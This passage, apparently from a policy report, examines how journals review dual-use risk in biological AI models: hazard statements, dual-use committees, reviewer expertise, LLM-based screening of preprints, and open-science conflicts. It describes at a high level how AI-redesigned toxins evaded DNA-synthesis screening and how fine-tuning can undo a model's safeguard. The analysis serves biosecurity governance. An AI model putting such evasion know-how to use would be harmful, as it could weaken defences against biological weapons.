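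### Will everyone write the same paragraph?

If a journal requires hazard statements but accepts weak and strong ones alike without comment, authors soon learn to write weak ones. The weak statement about Hasp could go into almost any paper on biological AI and would take no time to defend, while the strong one would draw questions from reviewers and perhaps delay the paper.

Public examples could make this worse. Shiying. H and ptnhean's repository quotes developers' statements verbatim to show people who don't know how to discuss the risk how others have done it. This helps beginners, but it also makes it easier to copy a paragraph from someone else's statement.

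Specific questions, such as "Which viruses are in the training data?" and "What happened when you fine-tuned the model?", are harder to answer with a stock paragraph because the answers differ for each model. An editor can send back an empty answer, much like a paper with no methods section. This takes some staff time, but the nested approach would limit it to a small number of papers.

Macleod and colleagues suggested a less demanding option for MDAR, in which authors complete the checklist and the journal publishes it without checking compliance. They expected this to raise awareness and make authors more accountable. For hazard statements, it would be a reasonable way to build good habits, and other scientists could at least notice when a colleague had written nothing useful. But those scientists could object only after publication, when the authors have usually released the model as well,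 so it would be a bad way to stop a release.

### Does a candid statement help the wrong people?

A reader could learn from a detailed hazard statement which misuse is feasible, how well the model does it and which safeguard fails. The Hasp paper's line about fine-tuning would be useful to an attacker for the same reasons it is useful to an editor. Shiying. H and ptnhean seem to have been aware of this problem, since their repository has a category for flagging information hazards, meaning information that could itself enable harm.

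The simplest solution is for authors to write two versions of the statement. The published version can name the general type of misuse and the safeguards, while a confidential version for the editor and selected reviewers gives the details. Urbina and his co-workers did something close to this when they published the number of molecules and a general description of the experiment but withheld some details that were available to the journal during peer review.

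That didn't remove the risk entirely, because readers still learned from the article that reversing the model's aim was easy. The researchers decided that the benefit of warning other developers outweighed the risk of giving potential attackers the idea. For most models, the general idea will already be obvious from the paper's title, so the public version of a hazard statement reveals little. When the misuse is not obvious, the authors could put even the general description in the confidential file and say publicly only that the journal has reviewed the risks.

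A journal that shares a confidential file with peer reviewers has to trust them with it, and they are usually volunteers who work on their own computers. For the few models where this matters, the editor could show the file only to one or two people with relevant security experience.

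## How journal dual-use committees work and how seldom they intervene

An editor who notices something worrying in a paper usually needs help deciding what to do. Some publishers have a committee for this. One of the best documented belongs to the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose 16 journals include the Journal of Virology.

Michael Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that ASM created its committee after a dispute over H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, two research groups submitted papers on H5N1 viruses they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. The Scientist reported that the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended leaving out details that could help terrorists. A WHO panel favoured full publication, and revised versions of both papers came out in 2012.

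### From submission to decision

Before a committee can review a paper, someone has to notice that it may be dangerous. At ASM, software searches manuscripts for worrying words, including the names on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. People also check each manuscript against a set of questions about possible misuse, according to *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023). Peer reviewers can also raise concerns. ASM's review forms have tick-boxes that alert the editor, according to *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*, the PNAS managing editor's account of a 2011 meeting, published in Science Editor.

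At the time of that meeting, PNAS and Science asked authors to identify their own work as possible dual-use research of concern, and could ask security experts to comment. Under the *Ethical Publishing Practice* of PLOS, a non-profit open-access publisher, authors must disclose whether their study is subject to consideration as dual-use research of concern, the publisher checks manuscripts at submission, and editors and reviewers must report any concerns.

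At ASM, staff, reviewers and individual editors can take a concern to the journal's editor in chief, who can convene the committee. Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023), in *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, report that the committee decides by majority vote on publication and any changes. Its members include current and former members of the government's advisory board, so ASM can usually get advice from within the committee.

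Science relies more on outsiders. Its editors consult volunteers, whom they often know through personal or professional networks, and try to reach a consensus. They revised this process after the H5N1 dispute, when they held back one of the papers for an extra review with its authors and the advisory board. Greene and colleagues note that much of the knowledge in arrangements like this one is not written down, so it is lost when people leave.

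Springer Nature's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, lets editors consult experts and send a manuscript for a separate peer review that assesses only the dual-use risk. PLOS can refer a paper to its own Dual Use Committee, which weighs the risks of publication against the benefits.

How a group reaches its decision can affect the result. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told the National Academies workshop about a report his company and Microsoft wrote on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. Reviewers disagreed widely about the risk, and he said the most cautious had an outsized influence because information was removed from the report until everyone was satisfied. The same may happen at a journal that insists on consensus, whereas a majority vote lets a committee overrule its most or least worried member.

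### What a committee can ask for

The editors at the 2011 meeting discussed four possible outcomes: publish the paper unchanged, remove the harmful details, publish it with an editorial that puts it in context, or reject it. A committee can also ask authors to add text. Springer Nature, for example, asks them to describe containment procedures when a study reports material that could do harm outside the laboratory.

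When journals review dual-use papers, they add material much more often than they cut it. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors who received papers that could help someone make a virus more dangerous almost always published them in full. They usually asked for more detail about biosafety and biosecurity, and often ran an editorial about the scientific value of the work.

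In 2005, PNAS ran an editorial explaining why it had published a paper that modelled what would happen if someone put botulinum toxin into the milk supply. The study was computational, so any danger came from what a reader might learn rather than from laboratory work, and the editorial did not reduce what the paper revealed.

Authors do sometimes remove details before publication. The Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers on a new type of botulinum toxin that resisted the available antisera, but only after the authors agreed to remove the toxin's sequence, according to a statement to the National Academies. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several times when an editor persuaded authors to remove or change details.

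A publisher can also contact the authors' institution, which, unlike a rejection, might affect what the researchers do next. Many editors at the 2011 meeting advised against this except in cases of suspected fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. PLOS now allows it for sufficiently serious dual-use risks discovered after publication.

### Do the policies cover AI models?

PLOS's 2026 policy does not mention software, models or weights in its section on dual-use research, and neither does the 2024 wording of Springer Nature's policy. Springer Nature's rule is still broad enough to include them, because it applies to any information that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety or security, and names chemical and nuclear threats as well as biological ones.

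PLOS's disclosure rule seems to have become narrower. In 2017, PLOS required authors to disclose "potential bioethics/dual use concerns". It now asks whether the study is subject to consideration as dual-use research of concern, and which committee approved it. The new question is easier to answer and check, but like the MDAR question, it allows developers who never needed a committee's approval to truthfully answer no, even if they have serious concerns.

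PLOS's long section on AI is about authors' use of AI tools in their research or writing. PLOS also forbids editors and reviewers from uploading unpublished manuscripts to generative AI tools, although it may use web-based tools for its own submission checks. If PLOS wanted to screen papers with a language model, as Sharma and colleagues did with preprints, it would have to run the screening itself rather than leave it to editors and reviewers.

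Sharma and colleagues argue that journals generally have not meaningfully updated their dual-use policies since the rise of generative AI. The report of the September 2025 meeting between publishers and WHO concludes that publishers need more expertise in emerging fields and better management of sensitive data and code.

An editor can act without a specific policy, as Barbara Jasny of Science did with the gene drive paper. The bigger problem is that nobody may bring an AI paper to the editor's attention when the flags cover only pathogens and regulated experiments.

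### The record so far

By February 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, according to Gordon and colleagues. In April 2025, Imperiale said that ASM still had not rejected any paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds, but had asked authors for changes. Both accounts can be true if ASM asked only for additions or rewording, or if it asked for the changes after February 2023. Neither account gives the number of papers the committee considered, so it may have approved dozens of alarming papers or hardly ever met.

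Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, said in July 2016 that six papers from 2015 and 2016 had needed a technical assessment and that the journal had rejected none of them because of risk. His figures are in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Six papers are too few to show much about how strict a journal is. A journal that rejected a third of the papers it assessed would still have about a 9% chance of rejecting none out of six.

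The best-known disputes also ended in publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, experiments on bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox. In each case, editors, journal committees or outside bodies decided in favour of the papers. These cases are a poor sample for estimating a refusal rate, because the public hears much more about controversial papers that journals publish than about those they quietly reject.

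Older studies also suggest that journals seldom intervene. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* cites a 2012 study by Patrone and colleagues for the claim that journals and reviewers hardly ever reject papers on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* cites earlier work, which found that only a minority of life-science journals had written policies for assessing dual-use risks. These findings predate the current generation of biological AI models and cannot show how many journals have adopted a policy since.

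Springer Nature expects refusals to be very rare. Its policy refers to the widespread view that openness helps society recognise threats and defend against them. At least one large publisher therefore intended a near-zero refusal rate.

### Why journals refuse so few papers

The most reassuring explanation for how seldom committees intervene is that dangerous papers are rare. The statement to the National Academies predicted that the number of manuscripts raising significant risks would remain relatively small. Sharma and colleagues scored 1,000 preprints on three groups of criteria: the outcomes that define dual-use research of concern, signs of a potential pandemic pathogen, and practical details such as production methods. Only 13 reached the threshold in all three, which offers some support for the prediction.

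If the other preprints with worrying terms were similar, there would be about 31 such papers among the 52,713 in the study, or roughly one in 1,700. Even these would not necessarily be dangerous, but the screen covered only titles and abstracts, which leave out most technical detail. The proportion would presumably be higher at a specialist journal on viruses and lower at one on cell biology or ecology.

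Authors might also censor themselves by dropping a risky project or leaving out details before they submit. EvolutionaryScale, a company that develops protein models, excluded millions of viral sequences from the training data of ESM3 and accepted that the model would be worse at some tasks. Urbina and his co-workers withheld details of their toxic molecules. But self-censorship probably can't explain most of the rarity of committee interventions, because authors must first have thought about misuse. Tim Stearns of Stanford University told the National Academies that it was possible to work at a very high level in biology while essentially not engaging with the issue.

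There is some evidence that dangerous papers in conventional biology aren't going unflagged. Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 preprints that contained none of their search terms. These averaged 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.16 for preprints with worrying terms. A simple word search doesn't seem to have missed much that the language model would have caught.

That result is less reassuring for AI papers, which the search terms and scoring criteria could easily miss because both came largely from official policies on pathogens and experiments. The test also didn't assess human reviewers, who might see a danger in the full manuscript that isn't visible in the abstract.

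The remaining explanation is that journals see the danger and publish anyway. Donald Kennedy, the editor of Science when it published the 1918 influenza paper, said he would have published it even if the government's advisory board had voted against it. In 2012, Nature's editors decided as a general policy not to remove key findings from papers or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, Nature's editor-in-chief, argued that such cuts prevent other scientists from checking the work and building on it. He also asked who would hold the missing data, who would decide who could see them, and how a university could keep them confidential.

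In the H5N1 dispute, the work came from more than one country, and no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full details. But an editor who rules out partial publication must either print everything or reject a sound paper. Most editors will find rejection hard to justify unless the danger is extreme.

A count of zero refusals can also omit useful work. The journal might have rejected the botulinum papers if the researchers had refused to remove the sequence, but they agreed, so the case doesn't count as a refusal. The count leaves out every case that an editor resolved by negotiation, as well as risky papers that a journal turned down for other reasons, such as weak results, before anyone had to decide about the risk.

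For pathogen research, the most likely explanation for how seldom committees intervene is that serious cases are few and journals strongly prefer to publish them with changes. Failure to flag risky papers is a bigger worry for AI models. Publishers could test all of these explanations with data they already have or could collect.

| Possible explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few dangerous papers arrive | Outside experts reread a random sample of submissions, without knowing which ones the journal flagged, and find almost nothing serious |
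| Authors censor themselves | In confidential surveys, authors report abandoning projects or removing details because of possible misuse |
| Nobody flags the dangerous papers | The same rereading finds serious papers that went through ordinary review |
| Journals publish despite the danger | Committee members rate a paper's risks above its benefits, and the journal publishes it without reducing them |
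| Changes make refusal unnecessary | Committee members rate a paper as too risky at first and as acceptable after revision |

The ratings would have to come before the decision, since people tend to adjust their opinion of a risk to fit what they have already done about it. The rereading should treat AI papers as a separate group, because a low rate of missed papers in biology as a whole could hide a high rate among papers on AI models.

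Little information is public about how journals' dual-use committees work or how often they intervene. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that even after official bodies began calling for risk–benefit reviews, they said little publicly about how anyone carried them out. Greene and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for organisations that manage biological risks. They contacted 33, heard back from 22, and published eight case studies, only two of which (ASM's and Science's) are about journals. Many organisations rarely write down their practices and are reluctant to share them publicly.

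A publisher could start by reporting how many manuscripts it received, flagged, sent to a committee, and changed or refused each year. For a large publisher, these totals would reveal nothing about any particular paper. They wouldn't explain why refusals are rare, but outsiders could tell a committee that reviews 200 papers a year from one that reviews two.

### A bat coronavirus paper in Cell

In 2025 the journal Cell published a study reporting that one lineage of HKU5, a bat coronavirus, could enter human cells through the same receptor as the virus that causes COVID-19. A participant in the National Academies workshop that year thought the research had received too little oversight.

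This finding is a hard case for a journal. People who watch for new pandemics need to know which animal viruses can already infect human cells, but the same information shows anyone with bad intentions a virus worth studying.

When the main concern is laboratory safety, a journal can ask which committee approved the experiments and what containment the researchers used, and it can contact their institution if the answers are poor. But the experiments are over by then, so refusing the paper would not undo any risk the researchers took, and it would delay a warning to everyone else. Refusal might discourage the next laboratory from taking the same risk, although this would depend on other journals refusing such papers too.

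A committee concerned about misuse would struggle to find something to cut, because the sensitive fact, that the virus can enter human cells, is also the main finding. Removing a few technical details might make the work harder to repeat, for honest scientists as well as others, but readers would still learn that fact.

Sharma and colleagues' screen flagged a similar paper, a 2026 preprint by Gracias and co-workers on how bat coronaviruses spread to new species. The preprint scored above the threshold for altered host range, altered tissue tropism (which tissues a virus infects) and pandemic potential. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to a gap between legitimate research and the unintended spread of knowledge, not to negligence by the authors. A committee that refused every such paper would block much work on preventing pandemics.

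Readers usually can't tell whether such a paper passed a careful dual-use review or was never flagged. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* recommends that more journals bring in experts from several disciplines and publish their comments alongside the paper. Editors would have to leave out any hazardous comments. Even a short note that outside advisers had assessed the risks would have given critics of the HKU5 paper something specific to dispute.

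### When the paper comes with a working model

Editors developed these remedies for papers that describe how to do something. When the Journal of Infectious Diseases left out the toxin's sequence, readers could not simply work it out from the remaining text. The omission protected people as long as the authors kept the sequence private.

If a biological AI model's weights and code are in a public repository, a user may never need to read the paper's methods section. Removing a paragraph from that section would mostly inconvenience scientists who want to understand or check the model. Adding safety text and an accompanying editorial wouldn't change what the model can do, though they might persuade some developers to be more careful next time.

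For a model, the nearest equivalent to removing the toxin's sequence is withholding the weights, along with any code and data that would let someone rebuild them cheaply. A committee would need to ask where the weights are, who already has a copy and what the authors plan to do with them. The manuscript may not include this information, and a committee of microbiologists may not think to ask for it.

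Opinions differ on how much compromise is possible over access to a model. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that people either have access to a biological design system or they don't. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," he said. Valda Vinson of Science saw access as a spectrum that depends on the circumstances. Brase is right about copies of the weights, but a developer that keeps a model on its own server can still limit access. EvolutionaryScale's options include filtering certain sequences, restricting access to vetted partners and releasing a model in stages.

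Under managed access, the developers would hold the restricted material instead of the journal, which resolves one of Campbell's old questions. Peer reviewers could test the model through the server, which partly addresses his objection about checking the work. Somebody would still have to decide who qualifies as a user and keep the service running for years after publication. Few academic laboratories are set up to do this, and a journal's committee normally stops working on a paper once it is published.

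The committee should first find out whether the model's weights are public. If they are private, it can make publication conditional on how the authors release them. If they are public, it can withhold only credit for the authors and the journal's endorsement.

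## Whether editors and reviewers can judge the danger

When a paper reaches a committee, the members have to estimate how much harm the model could do. Premise 3 is that they can, but Michael Imperiale, who described ASM's committee to the National Academies workshop, said that most people who do this kind of review "don't know, really, what the concerns are".

### What an assessor needs to know

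An assessor has to understand what the model can do. Machine-learning researchers and computational biologists usually do, and many of a journal's ordinary peer reviewers for a paper on a protein model come from those fields. They can tell whether the tests support the paper's claims and whether fine-tuning might restore an ability that the developers removed. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, told the workshop that funders are less able to analyse a model's risks than the researchers who build it. Editors have much the same disadvantage.

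Judging the danger also requires knowing what would help an attacker. Virologists, toxin specialists, government biodefence staff and people who screen DNA orders have a better idea of which steps in making a weapon are hard. A machine-learning reviewer might see that a model predicts some property of viruses very accurately, but not know whether the lack of it was holding anyone back. Ordinary biologists may not know either. Imperiale said he hadn't heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the US government's advisory board.

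A vaccine researcher can estimate how much time a model would save, and a security specialist can estimate how much it would help an attacker, but no profession specialises in weighing the benefit against the harm. Neither expert has special authority to say how much risk of a pandemic is worth taking for a faster vaccine. The answer depends partly on values, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to publish it.

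For Hasp, the fictional protein-design model, a machine-learning reviewer could check the result after fine-tuning. A virologist could say whether better attachment to human cells would solve a real problem for an attacker. The editor would still have to decide whether keeping the weights private was worth the inconvenience to drug researchers.

It is unclear how many people are qualified in both machine learning and biosecurity. Speakers at the workshop complained about a lack of guidance and resources but did not estimate the number. In a Microsoft Research podcast in October 2025, Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, said that she and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience receive alerts about dozens of interesting papers on AI and biology every week, but see one that applies such AI to biosecurity only once or twice a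 year. This is an impression of how often papers appear, not a count of people, but it suggests that far more researchers build these models than work on defending against their misuse.

It is also unclear how many specialists an editor has to ask before one agrees to help. Any general shortage of peer reviewers would make the search harder.

Even institutions with much larger budgets than a journal find these decisions difficult. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory works on biodefence for the US government and already has a process for reviewing dual-use research. Jim Brase, who works there, said "we definitely do not have the tools that we need" to decide consistently which data and models to release. Patangay said his organisation had trouble finding the right resources and brought in outside experts.

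### Two years to publish a security flaw

Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete case to discuss. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a well-known toxin so that the screening software would miss it. Wittmann produced thousands of redesigned versions on a computer. Twist and another large DNA supplier ran these versions through their screening software, which missed them.

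The researchers kept the discovery confidential, as computer security specialists do with a software flaw until a fix is ready. Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. To check that the fixes would work for more than one toxin, the researchers extended the test to 72 proteins of concern. This confidential work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, and DNA companies in many countries then adopted the improved software. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reported that the new software caught almost all the potentially hazardous sequences. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they did not know how many would be toxic.

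They wrote the first version of their paper within a month. Wittmann says they then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it.

Horvitz's team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Alexanian heard some people argue that scientists should never share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, and others that nobody can build defences without it. The Tech reports that a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council read an early version and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

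The team released a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. Diggans told the National Academies workshop the following April that the most cautious reviewers had an outsized influence on what the preprint left out, and that each reviewer's opinion had followed that person's own tolerance for risk. An experiment could not settle the disagreement, because nobody could responsibly make the proteins to find out whether they worked as weapons.

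This is a more serious problem for premise 3 than a lack of expertise, because these reviewers were chosen for their knowledge. If reviewers' opinions depend on their temperament, an editor who happens to invite three cautious experts will restrict a paper that another editor would publish in full. Diggans was describing his impression, not a measured correlation, but it fits what Alexanian and Horvitz remembered about the advice they received.

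The authors left some sensitive details out of their submission to Science and explained why, but the journal's peer reviewers asked for some of them. According to The Tech, Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Peer reviewers usually ask for enough detail to check a result, while security advisers tend to ask authors to remove detail, so an editor who consulted only one of these groups would have received one-sided advice.

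### The arrangement that Science accepted

The authors made progress by narrowing the question to what someone could do with each piece of information, and whether publishing it would change the risk at all, given what was already public. Alexanian said this comparison allowed them to publish more. The final article, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), contains a lot of information that the preprint left out.

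They sorted the material that still worried them into three tiers. One contains the redesigned sequences, another adds whether the screening software caught each one, and the most restricted contains the code. Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Those approved sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said that anyone IBBIS turns down will receive the reasons and can dispute them.

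Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release the material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running indefinitely. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage hazardous information.

The case shows that experts who disagree about secrecy in general can still agree on what to do with a particular file. But the editors had a lot of help. The researchers had pointed out the hazard themselves, consulted the specialists, and found and funded an organisation to control access. Science had to decide whether their plan was acceptable, which is much easier than discovering a danger that a paper doesn't mention. A university laboratory with a new protein model would rarely have Microsoft's money or contacts.

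A journal also could not spend this long on every worrying paper. Wittmann hopes that other researchers will need less time now that they have an example to follow. They probably will, at least where the sensitive material is data and code that a third party can hold.

### Reviewers who agreed easily

EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3, had a much easier time with its outside reviewers, who reached agreement fairly readily. It asked them whether a model would make harm more likely or lower the barriers to misuse, and whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks. Nick Sofroniew, who represented the company at the National Academies workshop, said it had told the reviewers to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones, and he thought this might be why they agreed.

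The instruction probably helped, because people can imagine almost any future misuse but have less room to disagree about what a model does today. But the two groups of reviewers also assessed different things. Diggans's reviewers were assessing a report on how to get past a security system. EvolutionaryScale had already left viral data out of ESM3, which may have made the release easier to approve.

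Reviewers can also agree easily and still be wrong. Those who considered only immediate risks might have approved the original Evo without foreseeing that fine-tuning would soon undo its safeguard. A journal could avoid this by asking separately what a user could do with the model now and whether any existing dataset or tool would make it considerably more dangerous. The second question still concerns the future, but assessors have to name a dataset or tool that already exists.

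Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary and a structured way to discuss hazardous information, so that people don't "talk past each other". RAND's Meselson Center has proposed one in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Assessors rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, then use a grid to combine the two ratings and assign the research to a category, from no risk to critical risk.

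If two assessors give separate ratings for how likely an attack is and how bad it would be, they can see which one they disagree about. The ratings can't make a cautious person less cautious, but an editor could ask for them before the assessors talk to each other, to see how far apart they are. If one assessor rates a paper's risk as critical and four see almost no risk, the editor can ask for that person's reasons without giving them a veto.

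### Screening papers with a language model

If specialists are scarce, software could at least select which papers they read. Sharma and colleagues tried this on bioRxiv preprints, and GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 it scored.

The model scored each of the 1,000 preprints three times from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, with the criteria in a different order each time. Sharma and colleagues flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion reached 3. This rule flags papers readily, since each has 17 chances to reach the threshold. It produced 142 flags for signs of a potential pandemic pathogen, 114 for the outcomes that define dual-use research of concern and 53 for practical details such as production methods, with some papers in more than one group.

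To see how consistent GPT-4.1 was across the three runs, Sharma and colleagues calculated a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha for each criterion. It is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing reliable conclusions, and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 didn't reach 0.80 on any criterion, though it came close on whether research made a pathogen more harmful (0.797). It reached 0.67 on about half of the criteria. The lowest figure was 0.33, for whether an abstract described ways to make or acquire a dangerous agent.

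These figures measure how consistent GPT-4.1's ratings are, not how accurate they are. The model could give a paper the same wrong rating every time. To measure accuracy, Sharma and colleagues would need a large set of papers rated by experts, which they plan to build.

When Sharma and colleagues gave the screened preprints to another language model, GPT-OSS, its average score was 0.19, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. The two models can't both be right about how worrying these papers are, which is some reason for caution about the accuracy of their scores. A publisher that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-OSS without changing the threshold would probably flag far fewer papers.

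The screen uses only the title and abstract, which for a paper on an AI model may leave out the training data or the location of the weights. Sharma and colleagues intend to extend the screen to full papers and code, which would help. Journals already have the full manuscript, so they could try this sooner than a preprint server that screens papers quickly.

### Five dangerous papers in 10,000

Even an accurate screen would create a lot of work, because dangerous papers are so rare. Suppose a large publisher receives 10,000 submissions, of which five are dangerous. Sharma and colleagues' screen suggested a similar rate, one in 1,700. If the publisher's screen catches 90% of dangerous papers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it will flag about 500 harmless papers along with four or five dangerous ones.

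| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous papers | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless papers | about 500 | about 9,495 | 9,995 |
| All papers | about 504 | about 9,496 | 10,000 |

The screen flags about 504 papers, and only four or five of them are dangerous. A flagged paper is therefore more than 99% likely to be harmless, even though the screen is right about 95% of the time. If a specialist needs eight hours to assess each flagged paper, the publisher needs about 4,000 hours of expert time, or roughly two people working full-time for a year. That is about 900 hours for each dangerous paper it finds.

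The specialists will make mistakes too. If they judge just 2% of the harmless papers they read to be dangerous, they will restrict ten harmless papers along with the four or five dangerous ones, so most of the authors facing restrictions will have done safe work. This is a good reason to start with a mild response, such as asking the authors a question, and to let them appeal.

A better screen would save time mainly by raising fewer false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless papers instead of 5%, the specialists would spend about 840 hours reading about 104 papers. If it caught every dangerous paper instead of 90%, it would find only half a paper more on average, but that could matter a great deal if the missed paper described how to start a pandemic.

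A quick first reading would also help. Suppose an editor with some training spends half an hour on each of the 504 papers and correctly dismisses 400 of them. That takes about 250 hours and leaves about 830 hours of work for the specialists, so the total falls from 4,000 hours to about 1,100. The editor doesn't need to know how to assess a weapon, only to recognise that papers such as a history of anthrax or a survey of bird flu vaccines aren't dangerous. But a hurried editor might dismiss a paper that is.

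### How journals could get better judgements

A publisher can reduce the work further by screening fewer kinds of paper. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 submissions describe biological AI models, and all five dangerous papers are among them. If the publisher applies the same screen to only those 300, it will flag about 19, of which four or five are dangerous. A specialist could assess all 19 in about 150 hours. The workload falls so much because dangerous papers are much more common in the smaller group.

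The drawback is that the publisher won't catch anything dangerous outside the group. It would miss less if it chose triggers based on what a model can do, such as the capabilities of concern discussed earlier, rather than a list of pathogens. Some workshop participants suggested a similar system, in which most research would pass quickly and a "yes" to a few key questions would lead to deeper review. RAND's framework also lets researchers who answer "no" to its opening question about hazardous information skip the rest of that part of the form.

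Journals could also share a panel of specialists. A single journal might see one seriously worrying AI paper in several years, which is too few for its editors to learn from experience. A shared panel would see more cases, could include people from both machine learning and biosecurity, and could record its reasons. Participants at the workshop wanted real examples of computational research that is and isn't safe to release, and a panel could produce them as it reviewed papers.

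The United States has tried something similar. According to Snyder and colleagues, whose argument appears in RAND's working paper, the government's biosecurity advisory board was supposed to give on-call technical help with difficult dual-use experiments. It rarely received requests and stopped offering this help after the H5N1 dispute. A new panel would therefore need journals to send it papers, no matter who ran it.

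A shared panel's mistakes would also affect every journal that relied on it. If the panel were overcautious, it could hold up a whole field, whereas an overcautious committee at one journal delays only papers submitted there, and authors can go to another journal. The panel's members should differ in how cautious they are as well as in what they know, and they should decide by majority vote, as ASM's committee does.

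Publishers could pay the assessors. At $150 an hour, the 4,000 hours in the example would cost $600,000, or $60 for each of the 10,000 submissions. With the narrower trigger, the cost would fall to about $23,000. Payment would let a publisher set deadlines and require assessors to keep files on a secure computer, which is hard to demand of volunteers. Payment would not immediately create more experts, so publishers might compete with governments and AI companies for the same few people.

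Standard tests would leave editors and reviewers with less to work out for themselves. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) recommended that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, develop a common set of tests for dangerous abilities in biological models. It also recommended developing ways to check whether safeguards work and tools for detecting highly sensitive data in training sets. Researchers could run these tests before submitting a paper, and a machine-learning reviewer with no security background could check whether they had done so properly.

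An editor still can't tell from a test score alone whether it is too high. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended tiered access for biological AI models before it had defined the risk tiers. Until somebody sets thresholds, assessors will have to interpret the scores themselves, and the more cautious ones will set lower limits. Even so, an editor with test results can ask the assessors to explain what they think a model with that score would allow an attacker to do.

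## The conflict with open-science rules

An editor might ask authors to keep a model's weights private because the assessors agree that the model is dangerous. The same journal probably has a policy telling authors to share their code and data with everyone. Journals wrote these policies to prevent losses to open science, and Premise 4 is that the gain in safety from a restriction outweighs that loss.

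### What authors have to share

Other scientists need the code and data to check a result and build on it. Public files also help a student in a small department, who may not know the authors or have money for access.

*Science* requires authors to put all their data and code in the paper or in a permanent public repository, according to *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025). The journal allows exceptions for reasons such as security concerns or personal privacy.

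PLOS Biology's *Code Sharing Policy* requires authors to release all code needed to replicate the findings, "without access restriction", unless specific legal or ethical restrictions prohibit it. Editors and reviewers should have the code from submission.

Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, encourages authors to make code public but doesn't require it. Authors who have written new code must include a statement about its availability, even if they cannot share it (*Supporting open science practices*). The statement should give any conditions for access (Springer Nature, *Our Code Policy*). A growing number of the publisher's journals, including Nature titles, also require authors to submit code for peer review when it is central to the work (Pastrana, 2026, *Supporting Open Code*).

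Publishers have begun to measure how well authors comply with sharing rules. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* describes a pilot that measured data and code sharing in 2,680 Science articles. Pastrana reports that all 205 research articles published in Nature Computational Science since its launch in 2021 share their code publicly. Each exception lowers a figure that the publisher wants to raise, so editors may be reluctant to grant one when the risk is uncertain.

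Funders have their own rules on sharing research. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required grant applicants to submit a plan for sharing their data, and it accepts ethical, legal and technical reasons for limiting what they share. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires open access to research data but lets grant holders keep data closed to protect their legitimate interests, including commercial ones. Both rules deal mainly with data and publications, so authors have to work out how they apply to a trained model.

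### When two rules collide

An author submitting to Science can cite the security exception, but at PLOS Biology the author would have to argue that a biosecurity risk is an ethical restriction that prohibits sharing. That reading is reasonable but harder to prove than a privacy restriction. Researchers who hold patient records can show the editor a consent form or a law, whereas usually nobody has formally forbidden the developers of a protein model to publish it.

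PLOS's own demands could even conflict with each other. Its Dual Use Committee might want to limit access to a model's code to vetted researchers, while its code policy forbids access restrictions. PLOS could fix this by stating in one sentence that a committee decision counts as an ethical restriction.

PLOS Biology's policy covers analysis code, software and algorithms, and it is debatable whether a model's weights, which are a file of learned numbers, count as any of these. If authors published all their code and withheld the weights, readers could not reproduce the results without retraining the model. But if the journal also made authors publish all the training data, withholding the weights might achieve little.

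This conflict has already arisen for a group at a US national laboratory, which Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. The group had built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population, and its government sponsor told it to restrict access. The group then found that very few journals would publish its results without open access to the model. Other interviewees described negotiating with publishers over what they could release and what they should hold back.

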